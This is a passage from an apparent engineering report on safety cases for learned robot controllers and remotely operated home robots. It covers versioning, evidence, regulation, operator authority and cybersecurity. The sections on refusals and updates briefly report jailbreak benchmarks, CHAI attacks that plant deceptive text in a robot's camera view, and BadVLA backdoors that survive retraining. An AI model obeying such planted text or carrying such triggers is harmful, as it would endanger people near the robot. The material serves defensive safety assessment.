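The number in the product name doesn't identify a generation. ER 2 is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, while On-Device 2 uses technology from Gemini Robotics 1.5. A claim that names "Gemini Robotics 2" could refer to either of these or to the main action model. Google DeepMind's page for the action model is now *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, so a safety case that cites "the specification on the developer's website" points to a model that nobody tested for that safety case.

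Naming the exact checkpoint fixes the model's parameters and nothing else. The rest of the system also determines how the robot moves:

| Part | How a change could alter the movement |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Someone deletes the line "never lift more than 5 kilograms". |
| Adapter (extra parameters trained for one robot or task) | Training on fast demonstrations makes the arm hurry near people. |
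| Action decoder (turns the model's output into movement commands) | The largest output now means 6 centimetres per step instead of 3, so the arm moves twice as fast. |
| Control gains (how strongly the motors correct an error) | The arm pushes harder against a trapped hand. |
| Cameras and calibration | An error of 1 degree shifts an object 0.8 metres away by 14 millimetres. |
| Gripper | Longer fingers touch the shelf before the model expects contact. |
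| Cloud services | A slow reply means that the robot acts on an old plan. |

The benchmark LIBERO-Plus made modest changes to simulated tasks on which models had been scoring about 95 per cent. Success fell below 30 per cent under some of these changes, and the models were especially sensitive to camera position and the robot's starting pose. Accidentally moving a camera could therefore affect a robot more than installing a new checkpoint.

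A model's system instructions can hold part of the safety design. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, a set of tests for physical safety, comes with a method for training models to reason about the limits of a particular robot body. The operator supplies those limits in the system instructions, so they aren't in the checkpoint. If an engineer copies the instructions from a large arm to a small one, the small arm's planner will use the large arm's payload limit.

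Cloud models are the hardest part to specify because the provider decides when they change. Google shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August 2026, 32 days after releasing its replacement, and told developers to change the model name in their code. This one-line edit replaces the planner on every robot that uses the model, so the deploying firm's existing test reports describe a planner that is no longer available. Utomo notes that every current model name still ends in "preview" and that there is no stable version.

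The new planner scored far higher on safety, so refusing the update would have been a poor choice even if Google had allowed it. The firm still needed time to test the new planner with its own robot. A company that depends on a cloud model should negotiate a notice period long enough for this testing, or have a way to run the robot without the planner.

A usable system version is therefore a list of all these parts, with an identifier for each part and one for the whole list. For a file, the identifier can be a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the file does. The firm can't hash a model on someone else's servers, but it can record the model name, settings and date, and send the same test images every morning. A marked change in the answers is a reason to investigate, although steady answers don't prove the model is unchanged.

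### Which evidence can move to another body

Parada reports that On-Device 2 can learn to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. According to the model card, success rose with more data from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on the SO101 robot and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on a Dexmate robot. The previous model reached 6.7 per cent on the SO101 and 33.3 per cent on the Dexmate robot.

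Teaching a robot a job can now take less work than checking that it does the job reliably. By the 3/n rule, a firm needs about 300 trials without a drop to support a drop rate below 1 per cent, which is more than the number of examples used to teach the robot. Once the developer has adapted the model's parameters to each body, the robots may also no longer share a checkpoint.

How much evidence can move depends on what the test measured:

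| Evidence from the first robot | Use on a second robot |
|---|---|
| The planner rejects a dangerous instruction | Mostly valid, if the planner, instructions and settings are the same |
| The model recognises glass bottles | Valid only with similar cameras, viewing angles and lighting |
| The robot grasps 99 per cent of boxes | A reason to expect success, but not evidence of the rate |
| Stopping distance, contact force and stability | Not valid; the firm must measure them again |
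| Tests of the separate safety controller | Valid for the controller itself if its hardware and software are the same, but not for its settings or stopping time |

Google's own figures show that the planner's score depends heavily on what carries out its instructions. Utomo reports that the same planner, ER 2, scored 74.0 per cent when a person operated the robot remotely, 60.0 per cent with an action model on a real robot, and 42.9 per cent with an action model in simulation. A person can presumably make up for a vague instruction or a bad grasp, so testing the planner with a skilled operator would overstate its ability.

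When several robots use the same learned model, a failure on one robot is better evidence about the others than a success is. If the model grips full bottles too loosely on one robot because it misclassifies them as empty, the firm should assume that it will make the same mistake on a second robot until tests show otherwise. But if the first robot never drops a bottle, the second may still drop them because its fingers are smoother. The firm should therefore keep one shared list of the model's failures and a separate record of successes for each robot body.

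### What a subclaim about the model can assert

The model-behaviour subclaim can cover whether the model does the job, refuses dangerous requests, and detects unfamiliar conditions. Each of these behaviours needs its own wording and tests.

For the job itself, the subclaim might be that "this model, on this arm, places at least 99 per cent of the listed boxes without an unacceptable violation". The condition about violations matters most, because a robot can complete a task unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, which checks recordings of simulated robots against formal rules about what must always or never happen. Models that completed more than 90 per cent of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs broke at least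 one rule.

Those percentages depend on the rules for what counts as unsafe. For example, a run counts as an unsafe success if the robot puts a coffee pot on the burner but hits another object on the way, though the collision might be trivial if the object is a sponge and serious if it is a glass of hot water. Even so, the results are a good reason to report the safe-success rate rather than the completion rate.

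The problem remains with newer models. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, relaying Ars Technica, reports that humanoids running the successor model assembled car components at Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96 per cent success rate. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the work as sorting parts into trays. At 1,000 parts a day, 40 attempts would fail each day. The safety case has to cover what happens in those failures, because dropping a part from shoulder height may cause harm, while leaving it in its bin does not.

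The evidence on refusals is more confusing. Google's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark tests whether disguised requests can get a robot's model to do something dangerous. UA.News gives safety rates of 98.8 per cent for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon model and 73.5 per cent for ER 2, while kv.by gives 99.5 and 82 per cent. The newer model does much better in both reports, but the figures imply that ER 2 failed on either 26.5 or 18 per cent of the attempts, a few months after it scored 97.9 per cent for following safety instructions. A firm should expect a model to do much worse when someone is trying to trick it.

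Other models have done worse still. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a set of attacks on GPT-6-series models in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Human annotators judged between 72 and 94 per cent of these attacks successful, and the models refused none of them. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's instructions, since an attack called CHAI works by placing deceptive text where the robot's camera will see it.

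A robot that refuses a request aloud may still carry it out. A subclaim about refusal should therefore describe movement, for example "when asked to do anything on the prohibited list, the robot does not begin the movement". The tester then has to record the commands that reach the motors as well as the model's answer.

For unfamiliar conditions, Google's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether the planner can tell that a task is impossible, refuse an unsafe call to an action model, and ask a person for help when it is unsure. These abilities matter because the On-Device 2 card lists unfamiliar tasks among the model's known weaknesses. The planner still has difficulty judging its own progress. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task only 57.4 per cent of the time.

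A subclaim that the model detects unfamiliar tasks needs both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Suppose an arm does 1,000 tasks a day, 5 of them unfamiliar, and its model flags 90 per cent of the unfamiliar tasks and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Staff would get about 54 alarms a day, and only about one in 12 would be for an unfamiliar task. They would soon start dismissing alarms, and the model would still miss an unfamiliar task every other day on average.

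### Training safety into the model or adding a separate guard

Developers disagree about how much of the safety should be inside the model. SafeVLA, a 2025 project led by researchers at Peking University and unrelated to SafeVLA-Bench, is a clear example of putting it there. Its training method sets a limit on unsafe behaviour alongside the usual reward for finishing the task:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ b

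Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost of unsafe events such as collisions, and b is the limit on that cost. The algorithm combines reward and cost into one score, J_R − λ(J_C − b). The penalty λ grows while J_C exceeds the limit, which makes training put more weight on avoiding unsafe events, and shrinks once J_C is within the limit, which shifts weight back to reward.

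In simulated household tasks, such as finding and fetching objects, the method cut the total penalty for safety violations by 83.58 per cent compared with the best earlier method, leaving about a sixth of it. Task success rose by 3.85 per cent. But the safety limit applies to the average penalty, so a model can meet it with many harmless bumps or one severe collision, depending on how the developers weight each event.

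The case for a separate guard starts with that remainder. Nobody can yet show from a network's parameters that it cannot output a dangerous movement. The model's safety behaviour also depends on the same cameras and reasoning as its other behaviour, so a deceptive sign that changes the robot's goal may also change what the model treats as safe. A guard with its own sensors doesn't share this weakness, and the firm can keep the evidence for the guard when the model changes.

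*When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions researchers who let a frontier model control a robot's hand directly and had to stop the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware. For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind itself recommends including controllers and hardware safety functions outside the model.

The best objection to relying on runtime guards is that they can miss some hazards and leave others in place. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that a guard can intercept an explicit hazard only by aborting the task, and that it struggles when a harmless instruction becomes dangerous as the scene changes. Suppose a robot is heating soup and someone leaves a towel beside the burner. A guard that stops the arm leaves the burner on, while a model that detects the danger can move the towel or turn off the heat. The paper proposes giving the robot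 a memory of skills for removing such hazards and finishing the task.

Some evidence suggests that making the model itself more careful helps. According to kv.by, Google says that reasoning in real time let Gemini Robotics 2.5 complete 43 per cent more tasks safely near people and 33 per cent more near obstacles. These developer-reported increases don't show how many tasks the model still failed to complete safely.

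The reply is right about towels and burners, and a guard's designer has to plan for what happens after the stop. But robots still need a guard on speed, force and position, where the limits are easy to state and a mistake can injure someone in a fraction of a second. Safety training also works well alongside a guard. If a model without safety training makes a dangerous movement once in 100 hours and the guard fails once in 1,000 demands, someone is exposed once in 100,000 hours. If safety training cuts dangerous movements by 84 per cent, someone is exposed about once in 600,000 hours. Both figures assume that the guard's failures are independent of the model's.

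A firm should be careful about claiming the second figure, because the 84 per cent came from a simulator and a different robot, while the guard's failure rate can come from established engineering methods. For now, it is safer to show that the risk is acceptable with the guard and an ordinary model, and to treat the benefit of safety training as an extra margin.

### A safety argument for SimLingo

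SimLingo is a research model that drives a simulated car using camera images and natural-language instructions. Its developers trained it partly on unsafe instructions, with a flag that determines whether the model should carry out such an instruction or reject it and drive normally. A claim that omits the flag's setting could therefore be true of one car and false of another running the same checkpoint.

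*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* uses SimLingo as its case study. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. The paper also extends the usual hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, by describing safe scenarios and the outcomes they should have. This helps with a model that takes instructions, because a safety engineer has to define what the car should do when the passenger asks for something foolish.

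Filled in for SimLingo, an illustrative argument along these lines might be:

- Top-level claim: "SimLingo, with this checkpoint and the flag set to reject unsafe instructions, responds acceptably safely to passengers' instructions in the listed simulated towns."
- Strategy: argue separately over instructions that are safe, instructions that are always unsafe, and instructions whose safety depends on the scene.
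- Subclaim 1: "Given a safe instruction, such as 'turn right at the junction', the car carries it out without breaking the driving rules."
- Subclaim 2: "Given an instruction that is always unsafe, such as 'drive on the pavement', the car stays in its lane."
- Subclaim 3: "Given 'change lanes now' with a cyclist alongside, the car waits until the lane is clear."
- Evidence: recordings of the car's path for each instruction, with and without other traffic.

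The third subclaim is the most valuable because it covers words and a scene that are dangerous only in combination. A test suite made of forbidden phrases would never include this case. The evidence also concerns the car's path, so the car would fail if it refused the instruction and then swerved.

The argument is weakest where it generalises from tested phrases to everything a passenger might say. If engineers test 300 phrasings drawn at random from real requests and the car handles them all safely, the 3/n rule supports a claim that it fails on at most 1 per cent of similar requests. The rule doesn't cover a passenger who keeps rewording a request until the car obeys. An assessor should record this gap as a defeater and ask for a separate search by people trying to make the car fail. A claim about a real car would also need evidence that the simulator's roads, cameras and brakes match the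 real ones.

### Regression tests and revalidation

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Revalidation means renewing the evidence for a claim, which may require new tests if the old ones no longer measure what the claim depends on. Regression tests are enough if the hazards, the operating domain and the assumptions behind the tests all stay the same.

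For a warehouse arm, the minimum might be:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| An identical motor replaces a worn one | Recalibrate, then run regression tests on position and braking |
| New wording in the instructions | Regression tests on every affected task, including refusals |
| A camera moves | Recalibrate and run regression tests; revalidate if the view of people has changed |
| New checkpoint or cloud planner | Revalidate model behaviour; run regression tests on the separate safety controller |
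| New gripper | Revalidate physical limits and human interaction, and retest the tasks |
| The arm moves to a busier shift | Revalidate the risk calculation, even though the arm is the same |

Retraining can introduce failures that the earlier version never had, and the old test suite covers the mistakes engineers already know about. For each new checkpoint, engineers therefore need to look for new failures as well as rerun the old tests, much as Waymo reassesses each software release against several criteria.

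Small regression suites also miss many regressions. If the old version drops 1 per cent of items and the new one drops 2 per cent, the firm needs about 2,300 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Both versions would probably pass a 100-pick test. For rare and serious failures, the firm has to rely on tests that deliberately provoke them and on a guard that works regardless of the version.

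### American and European rules on change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the more developed system for software that its maker expects to retrain. Under a law passed in 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan should contain three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

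A warehouse could borrow this idea, although its robots aren't medical devices. Its plan might allow the supplier to retrain an arm on new carton sizes if the new checkpoint drops no more than 0.5 per cent of 3,000 test items, breaks no safety rule and leaves the safety controller unchanged. A new gripper or a job near untrained visitors would fall outside the plan and need a new decision. The main benefit is that the supplier and the warehouse agree on the pass mark before either sees the results.

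Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the machine or the affected part.

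If a warehouse installs a new checkpoint that makes an arm swing wildly inside a locked cage, this probably isn't a substantial modification, because the risk to anyone outside hasn't changed and the cage needs no alteration. If the warehouse fits a blade to an arm beside workers and has to add a light curtain wired into the safety controller, that probably is a substantial modification, and the warehouse would legally become a manufacturer.

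Some updates fall between those cases. An update might double the number of boxes that the arm leaves balanced on the edge of a shelf. This increases the risk, but if the remedy is to retrain the model, no new guard or change to the safety controller is necessary, and the legal test may not be met. The deployment claim would still be false, so a firm can't use the legal definition to decide when to revalidate.

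The FDA and the EU both treat planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones. The FDA reviews the plan in advance, while under the EU definition the manufacturer's own planning helps keep a change from counting as substantial. A manufacturer has an incentive to describe its planned changes broadly, so an assessor should check that it tested the changes it says it foresaw.

The EU regulation also requires an outside body to take part in assessing any system that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A learned controller that only moves boxes, with a conventional safety controller above it, would avoid this requirement. A neural network that decides when to stop for a person could fall under it, although it is debatable whether a network is "self-evolving" if its parameters no longer change after delivery.

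Under the regulation's general safety requirements, such a machine's control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine must also log each version of safety software installed on it and keep that record for five years after the installation. The log might not include the checkpoint of a learned controller with no safety function, so a firm that wants to be able to reconstruct an accident should also record the whole system version.

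The Machinery Regulation, as adopted, applies from 20 January 2027. The EU amended its separate AI Act in 2026, so a firm should check the current text of both laws for the duties and dates that apply to its robot.

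## Home robots with remote operators: authority and security

A complete list of software versions doesn't show who was controlling a robot when it hurt someone. This matters most for robots that people sometimes operate remotely, such as NEO, a home humanoid from the American company 1X. NEO does simple chores by itself, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can take control for harder ones. A deployment claim for NEO therefore has to state which commands the robot follows when those from the owner, the employee and the learned model conflict.

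### Who can command NEO

According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the owner can speak to the robot, schedule chores in an app, or pilot it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a VR headset. NEO works by itself by default. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert", who guides the robot through the work while it learns.

The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that an operator can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and admitted the operator by voice or phone. While the operator is connected, the rings of light that serve as the robot's ears show a different colour. The Jerusalem Post reports that the owner also chooses the tasks in the app. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that the operator sees and hears through the robot during a session.

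Owners can mark rooms as no-go zones, and 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view. SMARTmania notes that blurring a face leaves the letters on the table visible. A no-go zone also keeps the robot out, so it can't clean a bathroom protected this way.

1X also blocks some tasks, initially including cooking, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. A safety case would have to state what enforces these limits, because a tired operator could still make NEO pick up a knife if the only barrier were an instruction to staff.

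Accounts differ on how much the operators do. The product page emphasises autonomy, but The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich admitted operators would do most of the work at first. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO for a day in 2025, the robot completed no task by itself, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. That test is now a year old, and *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promises new abilities with every software update. Until independent tests show otherwise, a safety case should assume that operators will do much of the work.

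Few people outside 1X have lived with its NEO robot. On 30 April 2026, the company announced full-scale production in California (1X, 2026). The robots were going to its laboratory and internal home tests, and it planned the first customer deliveries for later that year. In late September, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described NEO as on pre-order and the delivery dates as company plans. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. There appears to be no independent evidence yet of how well the approval process works in customers' homes.

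The company's contracts don't supply the missing information. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that the specifications on its website are a general illustration and not a warranty, and buyers see the terms of sale only when they purchase. A safety case therefore can't rely on the page's walking speed of 1.4 metres per second as a limit.

### An authority table for a home

1X's published rules mostly concern the owner and the operator, but a home usually contains other people. The table below is an illustrative allocation of authority over a robot like NEO, not 1X's own. "Override" means replacing someone else's command. "Stop" means bringing the robot to a minimum-risk condition, such as sitting down.

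| | Request | Approve | Override | Stop | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Any permitted task | Operator sessions, rooms, new kinds of task | Model and operator | Yes | Yes, if in the room | Accepts new functions |
| Another adult resident | Tasks on the owner's list | Being on camera | Can end any remote session | Yes | Yes, if in the room | No |
| Visitor | Harmless tasks, such as fetching water | No | No | Yes | No | No |
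| Remote operator | Steps of the booked task | No | Model, during the session | Yes | Only if someone in the room agrees | No |
| Maker | No | No | No | Yes, including the whole fleet | Lifts a fleet stop, then residents restart | Signs and sends software |
| Learned model | Movements and help | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Protective controller | No | Allows movements within fixed limits | Any movement command | Yes | No | No |

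Everyone can stop the robot, but only a few people can restart it, because a needless stop usually only causes a delay, while a restart can injure someone the operator's cameras don't show, like the technician behind the warehouse arm.

The owner's rights should also depend on where the owner is. An owner piloting NEO from a hotel has the same narrow view as a remote operator and probably less practice. And if a couple separates and the partner who moves out keeps the account, that partner could use the robot to watch and follow the one who stayed. Residents must therefore be able to end any remote session, including the owner's.

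Voice commands make the table harder to enforce. 1X says on its product page that people can reach all of NEO's features by speaking to it. Jang and colleagues say that NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it, but that does not mean it can recognise who is speaking. They also say that it opens doors for guests from the first day. If the robot obeys any voice, a stranger could shout through the letterbox for it to unlock the door. Opening an outside door or admitting an operator should require confirmation on a resident's phone.

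The learned model can request a remote operator but can't grant one access. This follows a principle in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* that a model may propose behaviour while the rest of the system determines what the model is allowed to do. The survey combines this principle with least privilege, the rule that each person, program and robot gets only the powers its role requires.

Nobody in the table can override the protective controller, even if the robot has fallen on someone's leg and its force limit keeps it from pushing itself up. A manual release that makes the joints go slack would help free the person without giving anyone a way around the limits. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, so an adult could usually lift it off.

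The right to update is the most powerful in the table, because new software could change the other rights. But if every update needs the owner's consent, an owner who ignores the request leaves a known security hole open. One compromise is to install security fixes automatically while the robot is charging, and to require consent for updates that add a function or widen someone's permissions.

### Why a remote operator can't replace the brakes

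Suppose a home robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second when its model asks for help, and an operator needs ten seconds to take over. If the robot keeps moving in the meantime, it travels 0.5 × 10 = 5 metres, which is longer than many living rooms. At NEO's listed walking speed it would travel 14 metres. The robot therefore has to reach a safe condition before it waits for help, and equipment on the robot has to deal with anything faster:

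| Event | Time available | What should respond |
|---|---|---|
| A glass slips from the hand, 0.9 metres up | 0.4 seconds until it hits the floor | The grip controller |
| A child stands 1 metre ahead of a robot moving at 0.5 m/s | 2 seconds until contact | The protective controller |
| A towel lies near a lit burner | Perhaps a minute | The model, then a resident |
| The robot can't tell whether a loose pill is rubbish | No deadline | The owner or operator |

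Ten seconds is a reasonable allowance for a takeover. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that 26 people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control without time pressure. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. Drivers respond faster in emergencies, but they take much longer to steer steadily again. A remote operator may also have to put on a headset and work out which room the robot is in.

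The safety case should use the slow response times, not the median. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 2.3 metres during a median response and 13 metres during the slowest.

An operator who is already driving the robot also cannot stop it immediately. With a video delay of 0.3 seconds, a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and a command delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second travels about 1.5 metres before it starts to brake.

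Remote operators can also miss faults because their attention lapses. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half-hour. Someone watching a robot that seldom makes mistakes has a similar job, so improving the model can make its supervisor less reliable. A company can measure operators' attention by staging faults during ordinary shifts and counting how many they miss.

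Operators also need to know what they are taking over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover convey the robot's state, the hazard, the task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. A good handover message might read:

*Standing still in the kitchen with a glass bowl in the left hand. Right camera dirty. Child 2 metres behind. You can hold still or put the bowl on the counter. The hand motor will overheat in 4 minutes.*

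Without the last sentence, the operator might spend five minutes looking for the owner. The robot should also keep itself safe until the operator explicitly accepts control, and record when they do.

1X says NEO's onboard computer runs safety-critical functions without heavy use of the cloud, which is right for a house with unreliable Wi-Fi. But the company says the same computer also handles perception, reasoning and decisions, so the safety case would still have to show that a frozen or compromised model can't disable the protective limits.

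### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose 100 robots each need two three-minute interventions an hour. That is 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy ten operators completely. If the company employs exactly ten, the operators have no time for breaks, and requests queue whenever they bunch together.

A standard queueing formula shows how much spare capacity helps. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that the interventions vary in length around an average of three minutes:

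| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 68% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 45% | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 17% | 8 seconds |
| 16 | 6% | 2 seconds |

Going from 10 operators to 14 makes remote help usable on an ordinary day, but it doesn't cover a failure that affects many robots at once, like the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars. If a faulty update makes 40 robots ask for help at the same time, 14 operators will need three rounds of three minutes each, so the last robots will wait six minutes even if no other requests arrive. If the internet connection fails, extra operators can't help. The claim should therefore state how long the robot can stay safe without help, and that time should exceed the longest expected wait.

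Booked sessions need far more staff than short interventions. 1X says customers reserved its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days. If each of 10,000 owners booked one hour a week, the company would need 250 operators, each spending 40 hours a week in the headset. It would need more if most owners wanted sessions in the evening.

A company short of operators will be tempted to have each one watch several robots. The deployment claim should set a maximum number of robots per operator, and the robots should enforce it by not starting any task that might need help unless an operator is free. Operator workload is also useful evidence about the model. If a software update doubles interventions per hour, the model's safety margin may be shrinking even though nobody has been hurt.

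### The roles in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives legal duties to roles much like those in the authority table. It covers only road vehicles, and its main provisions are not yet fully in force, but it is a useful comparison:

| Role in the Act | Responsibility | Nearest equivalent for a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company answers for how the vehicle drives itself. | The maker |
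| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle isn't liable for how it drives itself, but must take over when it properly demands this. | An owner who is at home |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | The company detects and deals with problems on journeys with nobody in charge. | The company that provides remote help |

The Act's rules on handover would suit a home robot well. When a vehicle demands that the user take over, the user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare, so a maker can't escape responsibility by sounding an alarm one second before a crash. The vehicle must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

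The Act also defines autonomy strictly. A vehicle isn't travelling autonomously if a person is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. By that test, NEO isn't autonomous during an operator session, and the operator is more like a driver. If NEO works for 1,000 hours without an injury and operators drive it for 700 of them, at most the other 300 hours are evidence about the model.

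The comparison fails in two places. The Act has no equivalent of the second resident, who lives with the robot but didn't buy it. Also, 1X would both make the robot and operate the remote help, which makes it easier to know whom to hold responsible but means that the operators who see the robot's mistakes work for the company that sells it. The safety case should include a way for these operators to report problems to someone outside the sales and product teams.

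### When an intruder has the operator's powers

Every rule in the authority table assumes that the robot can tell who is giving a command. An intruder who gets the operator's powers can see into the home and move the robot's hands. An intruder who controls the robot's software can also approve sessions, ignore the stop command and leave the ear lights in their normal colour. The cybersecurity subclaim might read:

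*Nobody can gain authority over the robot except through the approvals in the table. Anyone who does so can't exceed the protective controller's limits or prevent a person in the room from stopping the robot.*

The second sentence is necessary because no company can promise that the first will always hold. According to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich acknowledged the risk of a security breach and said that NEO has several layers of protection against harming people.

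In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a group of flaws, called UniPwn, in humanoid and four-legged robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) says that an intruder could gain full control of a robot, which could then look for others nearby and potentially affect a whole fleet. VicOne, which sells robot security products, sponsored the article.

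The researchers said they had first contacted Unitree months earlier and the company had stopped replying. After the disclosure, Unitree said publicly that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Owners couldn't tell from this statement whether their robots were still vulnerable. A maker's claim should include a deadline for answering security reports and a way for owners to check whether their robot has the fix.

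The usual statistics are also unreliable for a flaw that spreads from robot to robot. By the 3/n rule, ten million hours without an intrusion might support a very low rate, but the rule holds only if the future resembles the past. Once someone finds the flaw, every robot that has it is at risk on the same day. The evidence therefore has to come from people who try to break in. Less research is available on cybersecurity than on physical hazards, which are the focus of most studies in Sárosi's review.

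### Identity, updates, lost connections and logs

The cybersecurity subclaim needs narrower claims beneath it, each with a test that could prove it false:

| Subject | What the maker must claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The robot itself verifies a resident's approval, and the approval expires with the session. | Give testers control of the maker's server and have them try to open a session. |
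| Updates | The robot installs only software that the maker has signed, and refuses old versions with known flaws. | Offer it an altered update and a genuine but outdated one. |
| Lost connections | The robot reaches a safe condition without the network and doesn't resume old commands when the connection returns. | Cut the connection while it is carrying a bowl, climbing a step and reaching past a person. |
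| Logs | Nobody who controls the robot can erase the record of who commanded it. | Give testers full control of the robot and have them try to hide a session. |

Where an approval is checked matters more than how many approvals are required. If the robot relies on the maker's server to confirm that the owner has agreed, anyone who takes over that server can enter every home at once. If the owner's phone signs the approval and the robot checks the signature, an intruder who controls the server still needs the phone. Each operator should also have a personal login that works only for the booked session, so that one stolen password doesn't open thousands of homes.

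A valid signature on an update shows who sent it, but not that the software is safe. The Robot Report describes research on BadVLA, a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a vision-language-action model. The model performs almost normally until a particular trigger appears, and the fault can survive further training. A maker that builds on someone else's model therefore can't assume that retraining will remove such a fault. It needs evidence of where the model came from and a protective controller that doesn't depend on the model.

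Lost connections can be dangerous even without an attacker. SlashGear reports that a Tesla humanoid collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its remote operator apparently disconnected. An attacker can also cut the connection deliberately while the robot is leaning over a bed, so a safety case can't just multiply the probability of an accidental disconnection by the chance that someone is nearby. The robot must respond safely to every disconnection.

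The log should record software versions, tasks, the movements the model or operator requested, the movements the robot made, and each approval and change of control. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends synchronised timestamps. Without them, investigators might not be able to tell whether the operator pressed stop before or after the robot hit someone. The robot should send a copy of the log to storage that neither it nor the operator can alter.

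Detailed logs conflict with the family's privacy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers contact details, payments and website activity but doesn't mention the robot's video or operator sessions. In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it uses data from real tasks to improve the robot and that owners can opt out.

Opting out of training shouldn't switch off the safety log. The log can be a list of commands, approvals and times, which takes up little space and reveals much less about the family than continuous video. The robot could keep video only from the seconds around an unexpected contact or an emergency stop. Residents should be able to read the list, since they are most likely to notice a session that nobody in the house approved.

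## What the cases share, and a complete claim for one warehouse robot

A warehouse firm writing a claim for its own robot can borrow from all the earlier cases, but they answer four basic questions differently:

| Case | What the claim attaches to | What bounds its domain | Who holds authority | Risk test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | A driving system and the company that maintains it | Roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic | The manufacturer, once a national authority approves the vehicle | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a careful driver |
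| Aurora's trucks | One truck model with one software release | A route and a list of conditions | Aurora, though the truck maker can ask for an observer | "Acceptably safe", in five branches |
| Waymo's taxis | One software release | The streets and conditions that Waymo serves | Company reviewers approve the release, and remote staff help the cars | Several criteria that reviewers weigh together |
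| Drone under SORA | A drone with its crew and procedures | Airspace, ground buffer and population density | The crew, within a national authorisation | Under one bystander death per million flight hours |
| Arm at a packing bench | The arm, tool, parts and layout together | The bench and the adults who work there | A safety controller can overrule the learned model | Force limits, and a failure rate for each stop |
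| Gemini Robotics 2 | A learned model | The robots and tasks that Google tested | The deploying firm has to decide | None, only success rates and benchmark scores |
| NEO | A robot and a remote-help service | A home, minus no-go rooms and blocked tasks | The owner, 1X and its operators | Apparently none published |
| Pond robot | A hypothetical robot | One pond with known hazards | The robot works without an operator's help | Tolerable, and as low as reasonably practicable |

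The claims that could support a decision to deploy are all narrow, and each no longer applies when a condition it specifies changes. Several also rely on a device simpler than the learned software, such as the pond robot's whiskers or the arm's safety controller, to limit movement. The rows for Gemini Robotics 2 and NEO have a gap in the last column, which a buyer would have to fill before deciding whether to deploy either one.

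### Why the risk tests disagree

Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots injures one worker per 400,000 robot-hours, and forklifts with human drivers injure one per 100,000 hours. The robots fail an absolute limit of one injury per million hours, but they pass a comparison with the forklifts because their injury rate is a quarter as high. Reviewers who weigh several criteria might still reject the robots if all the injured workers were night cleaners. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", whether the robots are acceptable depends on whether a cheap bumper would have prevented some of the injuries.

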